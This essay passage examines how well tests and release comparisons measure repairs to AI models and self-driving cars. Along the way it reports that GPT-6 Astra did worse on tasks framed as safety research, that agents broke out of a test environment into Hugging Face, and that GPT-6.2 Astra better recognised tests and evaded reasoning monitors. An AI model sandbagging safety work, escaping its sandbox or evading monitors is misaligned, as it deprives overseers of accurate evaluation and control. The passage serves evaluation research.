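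Added instructions can also make a fault worse. OpenAI researchers found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work when a task was described as safety research, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking checklist, compared with about 16% when a matching task was described as capabilities work. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. The researchers had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. They had not seen it in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and in most affected sessions their monitors did not flag it as misaligned.

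GPT-6 Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the tests OpenAI published, and the gains were largest on tests that resembled a known failure. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post about the release, reports that misconduct in a test built to resemble this incident fell from 55.4% with Sol to zero with Astra. In more realistic work environments, it fell by a factor of only two or three. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own Codex tasks. Similarly, in Anthropic's training experiments, practice on dilemmas like those in a test did little to improve conduct elsewhere. But OpenAI changed much else between the two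 models, and the tests differ in difficulty, so the gap between a 100% reduction and a 50% reduction does not directly measure how far a particular correction carried over.

Even in good tests, a model may not behave as it does in use. OpenAI writes in *How we measure alignment* that it often builds a fixed test after it finds a failure, and that it is uncertain how well such tests predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

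A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better in it. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test scores still helped to rank them.

### Separating the repair from everything else

The effect of a repair is the difference between what the repaired system did and what the unrepaired system would have done with the same inputs. Records from use normally show only what the repaired system did. Waymo updated all the affected cars, so no group with the old software remained for comparison. Keeping such a group would have left a known fault in cars that drive near children.

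A developer can sometimes avoid this problem by running both versions on recorded inputs. That would also give the negative flip rate, which the published figures for these four cases do not include. The method suits a language model that answers single questions but works less well for a car, because once the new version brakes where the old one drove on, the recording no longer shows how other drivers would have reacted.

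Another weakness of comparing two releases of a language model is that developers change many things at once. GPT-6.2's answers use fewer tokens than its predecessor's, and OpenAI describes the writing as more direct, with less filler. A shorter report may omit the fact that a file is missing for the same reason that it omits filler. OpenAI also adjusted how readily the models refuse high-risk requests, after finding that they had become easier to trick into answering. Either of these changes, or the new training, might have affected the omissions. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to train versions that differ in only one respect, as Anthropic did in its experiments on Sonnet 4.

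The choice of what to publish also affects the result. Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* that Google's safety report compares Argon with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always scores better. OpenAI states in its GPT-5.2 system card that two tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions used data split from the training data, and so do not show how the model would handle new attacks. In the later GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that the scores for older models come from recent versions of them and may differ from those published before. A reader who compares a "before" figure from an old card with an "after" figure from a new one may therefore also be measuring a change in the older model.

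These four cases are also not a fair sample of repairs. NHTSA opened its query because violations had continued, and Google explained its image generator after public complaints. Regulators have no reason to investigate a repair that works, and developers have little reason to apologise for one, so public records of this kind probably overrepresent failures. Reports that accompany a new model may overrepresent successes, because the developer is also trying to persuade people to use it.
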